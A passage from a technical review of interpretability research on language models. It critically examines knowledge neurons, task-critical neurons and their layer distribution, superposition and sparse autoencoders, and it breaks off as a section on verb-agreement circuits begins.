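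The interventions are better evidence. For inconsistent facts, suppressing or amplifying the neurons found for one wording had a large effect on that wording, while changing those found for the other wordings affected it much less. The effect was smallest for the neurons common to all the other wordings, but that comparison means little because the sets barely overlap, leaving almost no common neurons to change.

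They also erased facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. In Llama-3-8B, erasure scored 0.30 out of 1 on other wordings of consistent facts and 0.04 on other wordings of inconsistent ones. Zeroing all the neurons found for any wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. It also more than doubled perplexity and lowered the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged from 0.90 to 0.50, so general damage may account for some of the apparent success.

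Chen and colleagues propose that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses for each query. To test the role of attention, they suppressed the attention scores at the positions that receive the most attention in each head. This lowered the values of the query's own knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer, but had little effect on neurons belonging to other wordings or on random neurons. Amplifying the same scores affected the answer less. They conclude that attention selects knowledge but does not store it.

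The first half of that conclusion fits the earlier evidence that attention moves information about the subject to the last token, where it activates feed-forward neurons. The second half doesn't follow, because suppressing attention would lower the same neurons' activations whether the heads only pass on the fact or also supply part of it. Geva and colleagues found that the weights of some heads link subjects directly to answers.

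Some neurons do serve several wordings of an inconsistent fact, which counts against the idea that such facts have no neurons of their own. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by a score that rises with average attribution over all the wordings and falls with variation between them. For inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, erasing the top neurons on this ranking raised success on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30 and increased perplexity by only 9 per cent. A search on one wording at a time tends to miss these neurons.

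### Different formats of one question

Wordings can differ by a few words or by what the model has to do with the fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compared formats such as open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice, and judging a statement true or false. For each fact and format, they trained a mask, which is a list of neurons and attention heads to switch off. They optimised each mask for three properties:

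1. Removing the units destroys the answer in that format.
2. Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out restores the answer.
3. Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

The masks were tested on wordings not used in training. On countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask's units lowered accuracy by 29 to 89 per cent in its own format and by at most 8 per cent in other formats. Blanking the subject also lowered accuracy, and copying the activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of that loss. The procedure prevented masks for different formats from overlapping, but they hardly overlapped without that rule either.

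These masks worked across wordings but not across formats. This supports the suspicion that searching over several wordings at once finds neurons that Chen and colleagues' separate searches miss, although the two groups used different models and the masks also include attention heads.

It is less clear that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each format. It could retrieve "Portuguese" from a single store and then use different neurons to write the word or pick the right letter. Removing the later neurons for one format would break only that format, and copying their activations would restore its answer. Since the training selects for separable units, it could find these neurons even if the formats also share a store.

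Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on masks, from following OLMo-3-7B through 105 training checkpoints. If all formats used the same store of facts, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it has mastered. In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 testable cases, the fact had not appeared in the second format by the expected checkpoint. This makes a single, equally accessible store unlikely, at least during training.

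### Neurons for an answer or for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. They used pairs of sentences that differ in only one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for the neurons in BERT behind the choice of "those". The search found neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every pair with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most pairs with "this" or "that".

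Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It raised the probability of most singular words. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

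On average, the search found similar numbers of neurons for grammar and for facts, in the same layers. It therefore seems to return a few neurons for any word the model can predict, so finding them is not evidence that they store a fact. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

They also found that suppressing the grammar neurons rarely changes the model's choice. The largest effect was a fall in accuracy from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which editing with knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control answers through a few neurons, but they are weaker evidence about what the neurons encode. BERT chose correctly almost every time before the intervention, and if it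 favoured the right option by a large margin, a neuron could contribute a good deal to that choice without deciding it.

Their definition of knowledge is also demanding. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, and the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They take this as a sign that the edit changed an association between words. But a model may store the two directions of a fact separately, and the failure would then show that its knowledge is fragmented rather than absent.

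*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more direct problem with the search. It used integrated gradients to rank the neurons in layer 11 on 20 factual prompts, with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons were in the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were unrelated. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that these neurons promote function words such as "the", which compete with the answer.

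Niu and colleagues also found three of those eight neurons, numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910, in the same layer of GPT-2, as neurons for the masculine gender of pronouns. If both papers used the same version of GPT-2, as the matching numbers suggest, the same search method linked these neurons to both knowledge about Paris and the grammar of "himself". The sample is only 20 prompts, and late layers often suppress the most likely answer anyway. Still, the overlap is a good reason to discard neurons that recur across unrelated questions, as QRNCA does.

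### Neurons for a task

Neurons may correspond to skills better than to facts. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that single facts cannot be localised, but that what the examples in a dataset have in common can be.

The fidelity test asks whether a method finds the same units when the wording changes. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o rewrite each one four times, and compared the results for the five versions in GPT-J. The average overlap was 37.3 per cent for knowledge neurons, 32.7 per cent for the top three layers in causal tracing, and 7.2 per cent for a method that finds chains of connected components. (The introduction of the paper assigns these percentages differently, but the main text and the final comparison agree.)

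The reliability test checks whether the interventions meant to confirm a location do better than the same interventions on random neurons. Doubling the values of knowledge neurons raised the probability of the answer for 85.1 per cent of facts, compared with 72.3 per cent for random neurons. Setting knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4 per cent of facts, compared with 82.6 per cent for random neurons. These figures count only the direction of the change, whereas Dai and colleagues measured its size, so the two results are compatible. Zeroing random neurons could lower the probability by a trivial amount for most facts, while zeroing knowledge neurons could lower it for fewer facts but by much more.

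Huang and colleagues then ran what they call a decoupling experiment to separate the content of a prompt from its task. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair on the same sum, with one prompt asking for the answer (e.g. "1+1=?") and the other for Python code. The neurons for the two prompts in a pair overlapped by 15.6 per cent. The overlap was 7.3 per cent among all the answer prompts and 8.6 per cent among all the code prompts. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that prompts with the same task share neurons.

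The comparison doesn't quite support that reading. By the paper's formula, the first figure is an average over pairs, while the other two count only the neurons common to all 1,000 prompts, a far stricter condition. All the prompts for one task also use an identically worded instruction, so the shared neurons could be tied to that wording rather than to the task. Separating the two would require prompts that ask for the same task in different words.

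For their main result, they averaged attribution scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages. They split 1,600 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset into two parts and ran the search on each. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42 per cent in Llama-2-7B.

Huang and colleagues compare this overlap with the 37.3 per cent for single facts, but averaging alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose a neuron's true average score on GSM8K is 1, and its score on a single problem typically differs from that by 5. The score on one problem is then a very poor guide to the neuron's average. Over 800 problems, half of their sample, the typical error of the average is 5/√800, about 0.18, so both halves will give the neuron similar averages. Huang and colleagues' curves show the overlap rising as they add examples. A high overlap between halves shows that the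 measurement is stable, but it would be just as high for neurons that belong to the format of the dataset.

The comparisons between datasets gave mixed results. The GSM8K neurons overlapped by 92 per cent with those for MetaMath, another mathematics set, which includes rewritten GSM8K problems, but by only 15 per cent with those for a programming set. However, the neurons for Emotion, a set of texts labelled by emotion, overlapped almost as much with those for mathematics (40 per cent) as with those for film reviews (43 per cent), although only the film reviews share a skill with Emotion.

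The ablation results are harder to reconcile with separate skills. In Llama-2-7B, removing the GSM8K neurons lowered accuracy on Emotion by 16 points, while removing Emotion's own neurons lowered it by 14. Removing the GSM8K neurons could not lower accuracy on GSM8K itself, which was already zero. After training, the model scored about 25 per cent on GSM8K, both when only the located neurons were trained and when they were removed and the rest were trained. Training the rest meant adjusting far more weights, but the result shows that the model can learn the task without the located neurons.

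Huang and colleagues suggest that mathematics and sentiment tasks both draw on language comprehension and multiple-choice skills. That is possible, but it would mean that "capability neurons" are much less specific to one capability than the term implies.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined single examples instead of averages. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. A circuit here is the set of units that a behaviour depends on. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the units with RelP and a version of integrated gradients and took the top 10 per cent. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the examples. They did this once with individual neurons and once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward layers).

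| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, integrated gradients (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across examples of a task, but they also recur across nearly all tasks, so ablating the circuit for addition harms another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Few neurons recur across examples of a task, but those that do matter much more to that task than to the others. The one exception was the task of choosing the right one of two names in a sentence, where ablating these neurons left accuracy unchanged.

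The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and an example's circuit contains about 23,000 to 35,000 of them, so even 3.9 per cent of a circuit is roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons. Huang and colleagues could therefore find a stable set of several hundred neurons for a dataset even if most of the neurons involved differ from one answer to the next.

It would be premature to call a neuron "an addition neuron" based on Li and Subramani's results. Their neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the easy and hard versions of the science questions, which come from the same benchmark. But most of the tasks are very different from each other, so a neuron that promotes digits would look specific to addition even if it has no role in adding. The circuits also depend on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had on average only 16 per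 cent of their combined neurons in common.

### What a weaker thesis can claim

Dai and colleagues' basic result holds despite the criticisms. Suppressing a few neurons they found with their score lowered the probability of the right answer far more than suppressing the most active neurons did. According to Niu and colleagues, other tokens were largely unaffected, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

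This supports the weaker thesis that, for many facts, a small set of feed-forward neurons contributes far more to the answer than most others do, across several wordings of the question. Under this thesis, other neurons and attention heads can also contribute, and the same neurons can take part in other predictions. The thesis is consistent with Chen and colleagues' improved ranking, the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, and the transfer of Yavuz's subsets to rephrased questions.

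But neither this result nor the neurons' higher activity on texts containing both the subject and the answer shows that the neurons represent the fact. Dai and colleagues had blanked out the answer in those texts, so a neuron that merely promotes the answer token would also have been active. Testing the neurons on texts with the same answer but a different subject would have distinguished the two explanations.

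The best evidence that a single neuron can have a stable meaning comes from neurons tied to the subject of a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond strongly and steadily at the end of an entity's name, across prompts about its different attributes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama was the same for most misspellings and variants of his name. Multiplying its value by −3 lowered the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, but lowered recall about Donald Trump only to 0.996. The neurons for 131 of 200 well-known entities showed this kind of selective effect.

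Yona and colleagues also tested activating neurons. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity's representation, and activated the correct entity's neuron. The correct answer was then among the five most likely tokens for 63.3 per cent of 109 questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which makes the result look better than a fixed setting would. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it. The effects were weaker in the six other models.

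A neuron like this helps the model recognise Obama rather than storing the fact that his wife is Michelle. All the facts about him depend on that recognition.

### How to tell what a set of neurons belongs to

The practical way to separate these possibilities is to ablate the same neurons on prompts that differ from the original in one respect at a time. For "The official language of Brazil is", suitable prompts are:

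- a rewording, such as "In Brazil, people officially speak";
- the same fact as a multiple-choice question, answered with a letter;
- a different fact with the same answer, such as "Vasco da Gama's nationality was";
- a different fact about Brazil, such as "The capital of Brazil is";
- the same question about another country, such as "The official language of Austria is".

The table shows where the logit margin should fall if the neurons belong to one thing only.

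| What the neurons belong to | Rewording | Multiple choice | Same answer | Same subject | Other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, in any form | falls | falls | – | – | – |
| The fact, in this wording only | – | – | – | – | – |
| The fact, when completing sentences | falls | – | – | – | – |
| The token "Portuguese" | falls | – | falls | – | – |
| Brazil | falls | falls | – | falls | – |
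| Naming official languages | falls | falls | – | – | falls |
| Completing sentences in general | falls | – | falls | falls | falls |

Each type of prompt should have several examples, so that one unusual prompt does not determine the result. For a task, the equivalent is to vary the instruction, the answer format and the subject matter separately. To test neurons for addition, one could ask the model for sums in words, ask it to copy digits without adding them, and give it subtraction problems in the original layout.

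In practice, a set of neurons will often give a mixed pattern, because a dozen neurons can include some for Brazil and some for "Portuguese". Ablating them one at a time, or in small groups, on all the prompts can show which neurons cause which drop.

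## In which layers task-critical neurons lie and which tasks share them

After ranking the neurons for several facts or tasks, researchers can count the top-ranked neurons in each layer and see which ones different tasks share. The results published since 2022 agree on several points, but each also depends on the score used to rank the neurons.

### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind HONES, did early work on where task-critical neurons lie, using classification tasks such as labelling a film review as positive or negative. Their paper, *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, introduced the term "skill neuron". They adapted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a few extra input vectors placed before the text.

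Each neuron's threshold was its average activation at one of the trained positions. The skill neurons were those for which being above or below the threshold most accurately predicted a text's label. Adding random noise to their activations lowered the model's accuracy on the task much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. Similar tasks had similar skill neurons. The same neurons mattered when the model was adapted in other ways that left their weights unchanged, so they probably formed before the adaptation.

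This method selects neurons by the information one can read from them, and only the noise test shows that the model uses them. It also needs a task with a few fixed labels. Later maps mostly use scores that measure a neuron's effect on the next token.

### Six types of answer

Yu and Ananiadou compared how much layers raised the answer's log probability for six types of answer. The table shows the total contribution of all attention layers and all feed-forward layers in Llama-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31.

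| Answer type | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers | Top three feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.28 | 1.74 | 21, 20, 19 |
| Capital | 5.03 | 4.30 | 21, 22, 19 |
| Country | 6.42 | 2.90 | 22, 21, 31 |
| Colour | 3.81 | 4.02 | 29, 22, 20 |
| Number | 2.22 | 5.60 | 31, 26, 29 |
| Month | 5.10 | 3.05 | 19, 31, 30 |

In both Llama-7B and GPT-2 large, the ten highest-ranked attention layers and the ten highest-ranked feed-forward layers were all in the second half of the model for every type of knowledge. Attention layer 23 ranked first in Llama-7B for languages, capitals and countries, and several of the same heads ranked near the top for all three. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of heads for one type reduced the probability of the right answer by 48.2 per cent on that type and by 8.7 per cent on unrelated types.

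Sentences of the same type, such as questions about capitals, use much the same layers and heads but largely different neurons. On average, only 14.1 per cent of the top 300 value neurons in Llama-7B ranked that highly in more than half of the sentences of one type. For query neurons, which help to activate the value neurons, the figure was 5.2 per cent.

Chen, Dejl and Toni mapped the neurons that QRNCA found in Llama-2-7B. Those for different school subjects formed visible clusters in the middle layers, while those for different languages were more spread out. Their map may differ from Yu and Ananiadou's partly because QRNCA uses gradients, which capture the effects neurons have through later layers. QRNCA also discards neurons that recur across many questions, and these may well lie near the output.

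### Image tasks in HONES

Wang and colleagues used HONES to map the top 1 per cent of neurons for four image tasks. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of these neurons were in layers 10 to 20 or above layer 25. Qwen's language model has 28 layers, so its second region is only the last few. Neurons for finding the right caption tended to be most common in the middle layers, while those for answering questions, reading text and writing captions were more common in the deeper layers.

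They attribute the difference to what each region does. Middle layers are thought to match the image with the text and deeper layers to compose the answer, so a task that mainly requires matching would depend more on the middle layers. This explanation is plausible, but two features of the method could produce the same pattern.

The choice of attention heads affects where HONES can find neurons, because it cannot pick out neurons in layers before the critical heads. The critical heads for finding captions were mostly in early to middle layers, while those for reading text and writing captions were in middle to late ones. Neurons in the lower middle layers therefore had more chance of scoring highly for finding captions than for the other two tasks.

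The second is the answer format. To find the right caption among 50, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to each, and the captions are ranked by the probability of "Yes". The other tasks usually require more specific words. Asking the model yes-or-no questions about the text in an image would show whether the middle peak comes from matching or from this format.

### Neurons shared between image tasks

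Wang and colleagues sorted the top neurons into 15 groups by which of the four tasks they ranked highly for. Each task has one group of its own and shares seven with at least one other task. The researchers masked one group at a time and measured the relative drop in performance. The last column of the table shows the average drop for the shared groups, excluding the most damaging one.

| Model and task | Task's own group | Most damaging shared group | Other six shared groups |
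|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, answering questions | 5.9% | 10.7% (with finding captions) | 1.0% |
| LLaVA, reading text | 6.5% | 9.8% (with answering questions) | 1.2% |
| LLaVA, writing captions | 6.2% | 14.3% (with answering questions and reading text) | 1.2% |
| LLaVA, finding captions | 2.7% | 6.3% (with answering questions) | 0.2% |
| Qwen, answering questions | 14.8% | 26.0% (with finding captions) | 3.9% |
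| Qwen, reading text | 9.2% | 12.5% (with answering questions) | 1.9% |
| Qwen, writing captions | 7.4% | 16.1% (with answering questions and reading text) | 2.1% |
| Qwen, finding captions | 1.8% | 3.4% (with answering questions) | 0.5% |

They conclude that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones. But in each of the eight cases, only one of the seven shared groups did more damage when masked than the task's own group. Comparing the most damaging of seven groups with a single group also favors the shared neurons. Still, chance and group size don't fully explain the result, because the same combinations of tasks did the most damage in both models, and masking equally many random neurons did little. Most of the top neurons belong to only one task, so the most damaging shared groups are probably smaller than the task-specific groups.

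Wang and colleagues also describe question answering as a hub, because the most damaging shared group for each task always includes neurons that rank highly for question answering. This is true by definition for question answering itself. Each of the other three tasks has seven shared groups, four of which include question answering. If the most damaging group for each task were picked at random, all three would include question answering about 19 per cent of the time. The agreement between the two models makes a hub more likely, but four tasks are too few to establish one.

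Which neurons matter for captioning also depends on what the images contain. All of the images contained text, and the group whose masking most harmed captioning included neurons for reading it. When Wang and colleagues covered the text with plain patches, the drop in captioning performance from masking that group in LLaVA shrank from 14.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the drop from masking the neurons captioning shares only with question answering grew from 5.0 to 11.0 per cent. Qwen showed the same reversal.

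Projecting the output of the feed-forward layers onto the vocabulary gives some indication of what each group of neurons contributes. In one text-reading example, the neurons specific to that task favoured words such as "transcribe" and "text", while those shared with question answering favoured pieces of the word in the image. This suggests that task-specific neurons help with the format and shared ones with the content, though the evidence is a single example for each task.

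### Scaling the neurons

Wang and colleagues also tried to improve performance, which general damage to the model rarely does. They froze all the model's weights and gave each neuron i in a chosen set its own scaling factor λ_i, so that its value became λ_i z_i. They learned the factors from 2,000 images by minimising:

task loss + β × KL(original predictions ‖ scaled predictions)

The second term penalises differences between the scaled model's predictions and the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. For each task, the scaled neurons came from the shared group most damaging to that task. The table shows the average score over the four tasks.

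| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5723 | 0.6259 |
| Learned factors for random neurons | 0.5718 | 0.6253 |
| Doubling the chosen neurons | 0.5773 | 0.6291 |
| One tuned factor for all chosen neurons | 0.5870 | 0.6311 |
| Learned factors without the penalty | 0.5780 | 0.6281 |
| Learned factors with the penalty | 0.5946 | 0.6403 |

The gains are good evidence that these neurons do more than keep the model functioning. In LLaVA, tuning a single factor produced about two-thirds of the improvement. Factors learned on the original images also helped slightly on other datasets, raising LLaVA's average from 0.510 to 0.515.

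The reported p-values, all below 0.001, are too low for at least some of the comparisons. On question answering in LLaVA, the learned factors beat doubling by 1.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96 across random resamples of the test data. About one resample in ten would show no advantage, which implies a p-value of roughly 0.2. Each resample contained only 500 examples, so the full test of 3,000 images is more precise, and the gain over the original model is probably real.

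The test does not show that the neurons contain the skill, because learned factors could also make the answers fit the dataset's usual wording, which would raise the captioning score in particular. The groups also seem to have been chosen on the same test images used to measure the improvement, which would favour them slightly. A stronger test would be to learn factors for neurons from a competing ranking and report how scaling for one task affects the other three.

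### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, covering 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks tested language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored neurons at the last token by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

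The overlap between two tasks' sets of top neurons is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 23 per cent of their neurons in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. Even related tasks therefore have mostly different top neurons. But random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

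The separation also depends on the cut-off. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. The most important neurons are fairly specific to a domain, much more so than the many weaker ones.

Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model solved a problem from another task, replaced their values with those from the alternative version of that problem. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons' average values as the replacements.

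| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains | Other tasks in the domain, mean ablation in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The main text reports average drops of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them, while the model-by-model figures in the supplement average 23.5 and 2.7. About two-thirds of the within-domain task pairs come from formal reasoning, so that domain dominates the within-domain average. Weighting each domain equally would reduce the average drop to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between domains was not statistically significant.

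Mean ablation had a much smaller effect. In Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 for the alternative values. Much of the 32.9-point drop therefore seems to come from adding evidence for the wrong answer. The domains remained distinct under both methods, so the finding that tasks in a domain share influential neurons depends less on the method than the size of the drops does.

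Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording to check that the pattern did not simply reflect similar prompts. These groups matched the four domains much less well than the groups based on neuron overlap. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, and it separated only the language tasks from the rest. That comparison is rather coarse, since 0.1 per cent of GPT-2 small's neurons is only 37 neurons.

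Neither check controls for similarity between answers. All the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number, so the neurons they share may only promote digits. If so, replacing those neurons' values with values from a problem with a different answer would still push the model towards the wrong digits. Comparing arithmetic problems that have numerical answers with ones that have yes-or-no answers would help show whether the neurons also take part in the calculation.

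### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Most maps of task-critical neurons include only those that raise the probability of the right answer. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons that lower it. They used four tasks, including sentiment classification and commonsense reasoning, and turned each into questions with four options. To reduce the influence of lucky guesses, they shuffled the options to make three versions of each question. They used integrated gradients to rank the neurons on five examples per task and discarded any that helped on one example and hindered on another. They labelled the 100 highest-scoring neurons "good" and the 100 lowest-scoring "bad".

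In Llama-2-7B, zeroing good neurons lowered accuracy by 42.1 per cent of its original level on average, and doubling bad ones lowered it by 44.6 per cent. Doubling good neurons raised accuracy by 14.3 per cent, and zeroing bad ones raised it by 10.8 per cent. Changing random neurons had almost no effect.

Combining good and bad neurons, 100 in total, lowered accuracy by 51.4 per cent or raised it by 16.7 per cent. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds work against each other. However, they tried mixtures from all good to all bad in steps of 10 per cent and reported the best result. Because this range included both unmixed sets, the reported result could not be worse than that of either set alone. The results for bad neurons alone are better evidence that some neurons hinder a task.

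A neuron is "good" or "bad" according to its effect on a given task. Li and colleagues found that the same neurons could help one task and hinder another. HONES produced a similar result in Qwen, where masking the neurons specific to reading text improved question answering by 3.4 per cent. Other neurons had consistent effects on all four of Li and colleagues' tasks. These neurons may be involved in general skills or in choosing an option, since all four tasks use the same multiple-choice format. Both good and bad neurons were mostly in the middle and top layers.

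### How the method shapes the map

Scores that project a neuron's output onto the vocabulary favour late layers because they count only direct effects. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 0, 0). A neuron in an early layer adds (0, 0, 2), which does not change the "Paris" logit. A neuron in a late layer, whose activation equals the third coordinate, then adds (4, 0, 0). Zeroing either neuron lowers the logit by 4, but the direct contribution is 0 for the early neuron and 4 for the late one, so a map of direct contributions would show only the late layer.

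Gradient-based scores correct for this, but measuring at the last token still favours later layers, because attention must first bring information there from earlier tokens. This may explain why Han and colleagues found task-critical neurons in early layers only for language tasks. They take this as a sign that the model processes language first and reasons later. But in several of their language tasks, the two versions of the prompt differ only in their last word, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so early neurons at the last token can respond to the difference immediately. In "132 − 129 =", the number that changes comes earlier, so attention must first carry the difference to the last token.

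Yu and Ananiadou scored query neurons at every position and found them distributed very differently from value neurons in the same models. The number of neurons that acted only as query neurons began to fall about 60 per cent of the way through each model. Scoring neurons only at the last token can miss many query neurons, as well as the early site that causal tracing finds at the subject.

The maps are therefore good evidence that a model turns information into an answer mostly in its middle and late layers, but weak evidence about where it stores the knowledge behind that answer. They also show that related tasks share more of their most influential neurons than unrelated tasks do, though the shared neurons may help format the answer rather than carry out the skill. A better map would score neurons at every token position, include their indirect effects, and vary the answer format separately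 from the task.

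## Whether single neurons are the right unit

Ranking neurons and switching them off shows which ones an answer depends on. The results are easiest to interpret if each neuron does one thing, but many seem to do several. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They led much of the field to look for other units, but in 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons.

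### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can work through a version of that example by arranging the concepts like the corners of a regular pentagon:

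| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Car | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Values can be negative here, as they can in a gated layer. To check for a concept, a later component takes the dot product of the two current values with that concept's row. If only "dog" is present, the results are 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and rain, and −0.81 for heart and car. A component that ignores results below 0.35 therefore detects only "dog".

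The scheme fails when dog and heart occur together. Their values add up to (0.19, 0.59), which gives 0.62 for apple and 0.19 each for dog and heart, so the component wrongly detects apple and misses both dog and heart. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. It also doesn't favor combining related concepts in one neuron, so a neuron's mixture could be arbitrary.

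Interference shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Two random directions in the 14,336 coordinates of a feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B typically have a cosine of about 0.008, compared with 0.31 or −0.81 in the pentagon. A large layer can therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, provided few concepts are active at once.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen, including when concepts are represented by directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent "dog" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, and the concepts don't interfere with each other.

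### What superposition would mean for a located fact

Neuron 1 in the pentagon helps encode all five concepts, but a test on dog prompts alone would not show this. If a researcher zeroes the neuron, "dog" becomes (0, 0) and disappears, so the neuron looks critical for dogs. The same change turns "heart" into (0, 0.59), which the later component now detects as an apple, and "apple" registers as both apple and heart.

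Editing has a similar problem. The layer writes z W_down, so an editor who wants a new output for "dog" must change W_down. But the values for "dog" equal 0.62 times those for "apple", minus those for "heart", so any change to W_down that keeps the outputs for "apple" and "heart" exactly the same also keeps the output for "dog" the same. In a real layer with nearly perpendicular concepts, an edit could change the output for one concept a lot and the others only slightly, but these small errors could add up across thousands of concepts.

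Under superposition, attributing a fact to 50 specific neurons would at best identify the largest parts of a wider pattern. If that pattern were spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, any 50 of them would contribute 5 per cent of the layer's output for that fact.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a second network, trained on the model's activations. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, it turns an activation vector x into a longer vector of feature values:

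f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The function g is usually ReLU or a variant of it, and the b terms are learned offsets. A second matrix rebuilds x from f. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few non-zero features. For the pentagon, a good SAE would have five features. Its encoder would take the dot product of x with each row of the table and subtract 0.35, so that a concept appearing alone activates only one feature.

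An SAE re-expresses the model's activations at one point using a large set of rarely active features. A transcoder uses such features to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation. Researchers have also built cross-layer transcoders, whose features can help predict the outputs of several later layers.

These units also have drawbacks. The reconstruction is imperfect, and what it misses remains as an uninterpreted error term. A feature can split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature can absorb cases that a more general one should cover. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes early excitement about the method followed by disappointment. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to fire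 on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text. *Methodological disaster zone* also cites the poor results of SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, where simple baselines did better.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not part of the model, so a knowledge edit that changes the model's weights to match a change in one SAE feature still has to change what many neurons add to the residual stream.

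### Circuits of neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested whether SAE features really give smaller circuits than neurons. Their benchmark of singular and plural verbs for Llama 3.1 8B has four tasks:

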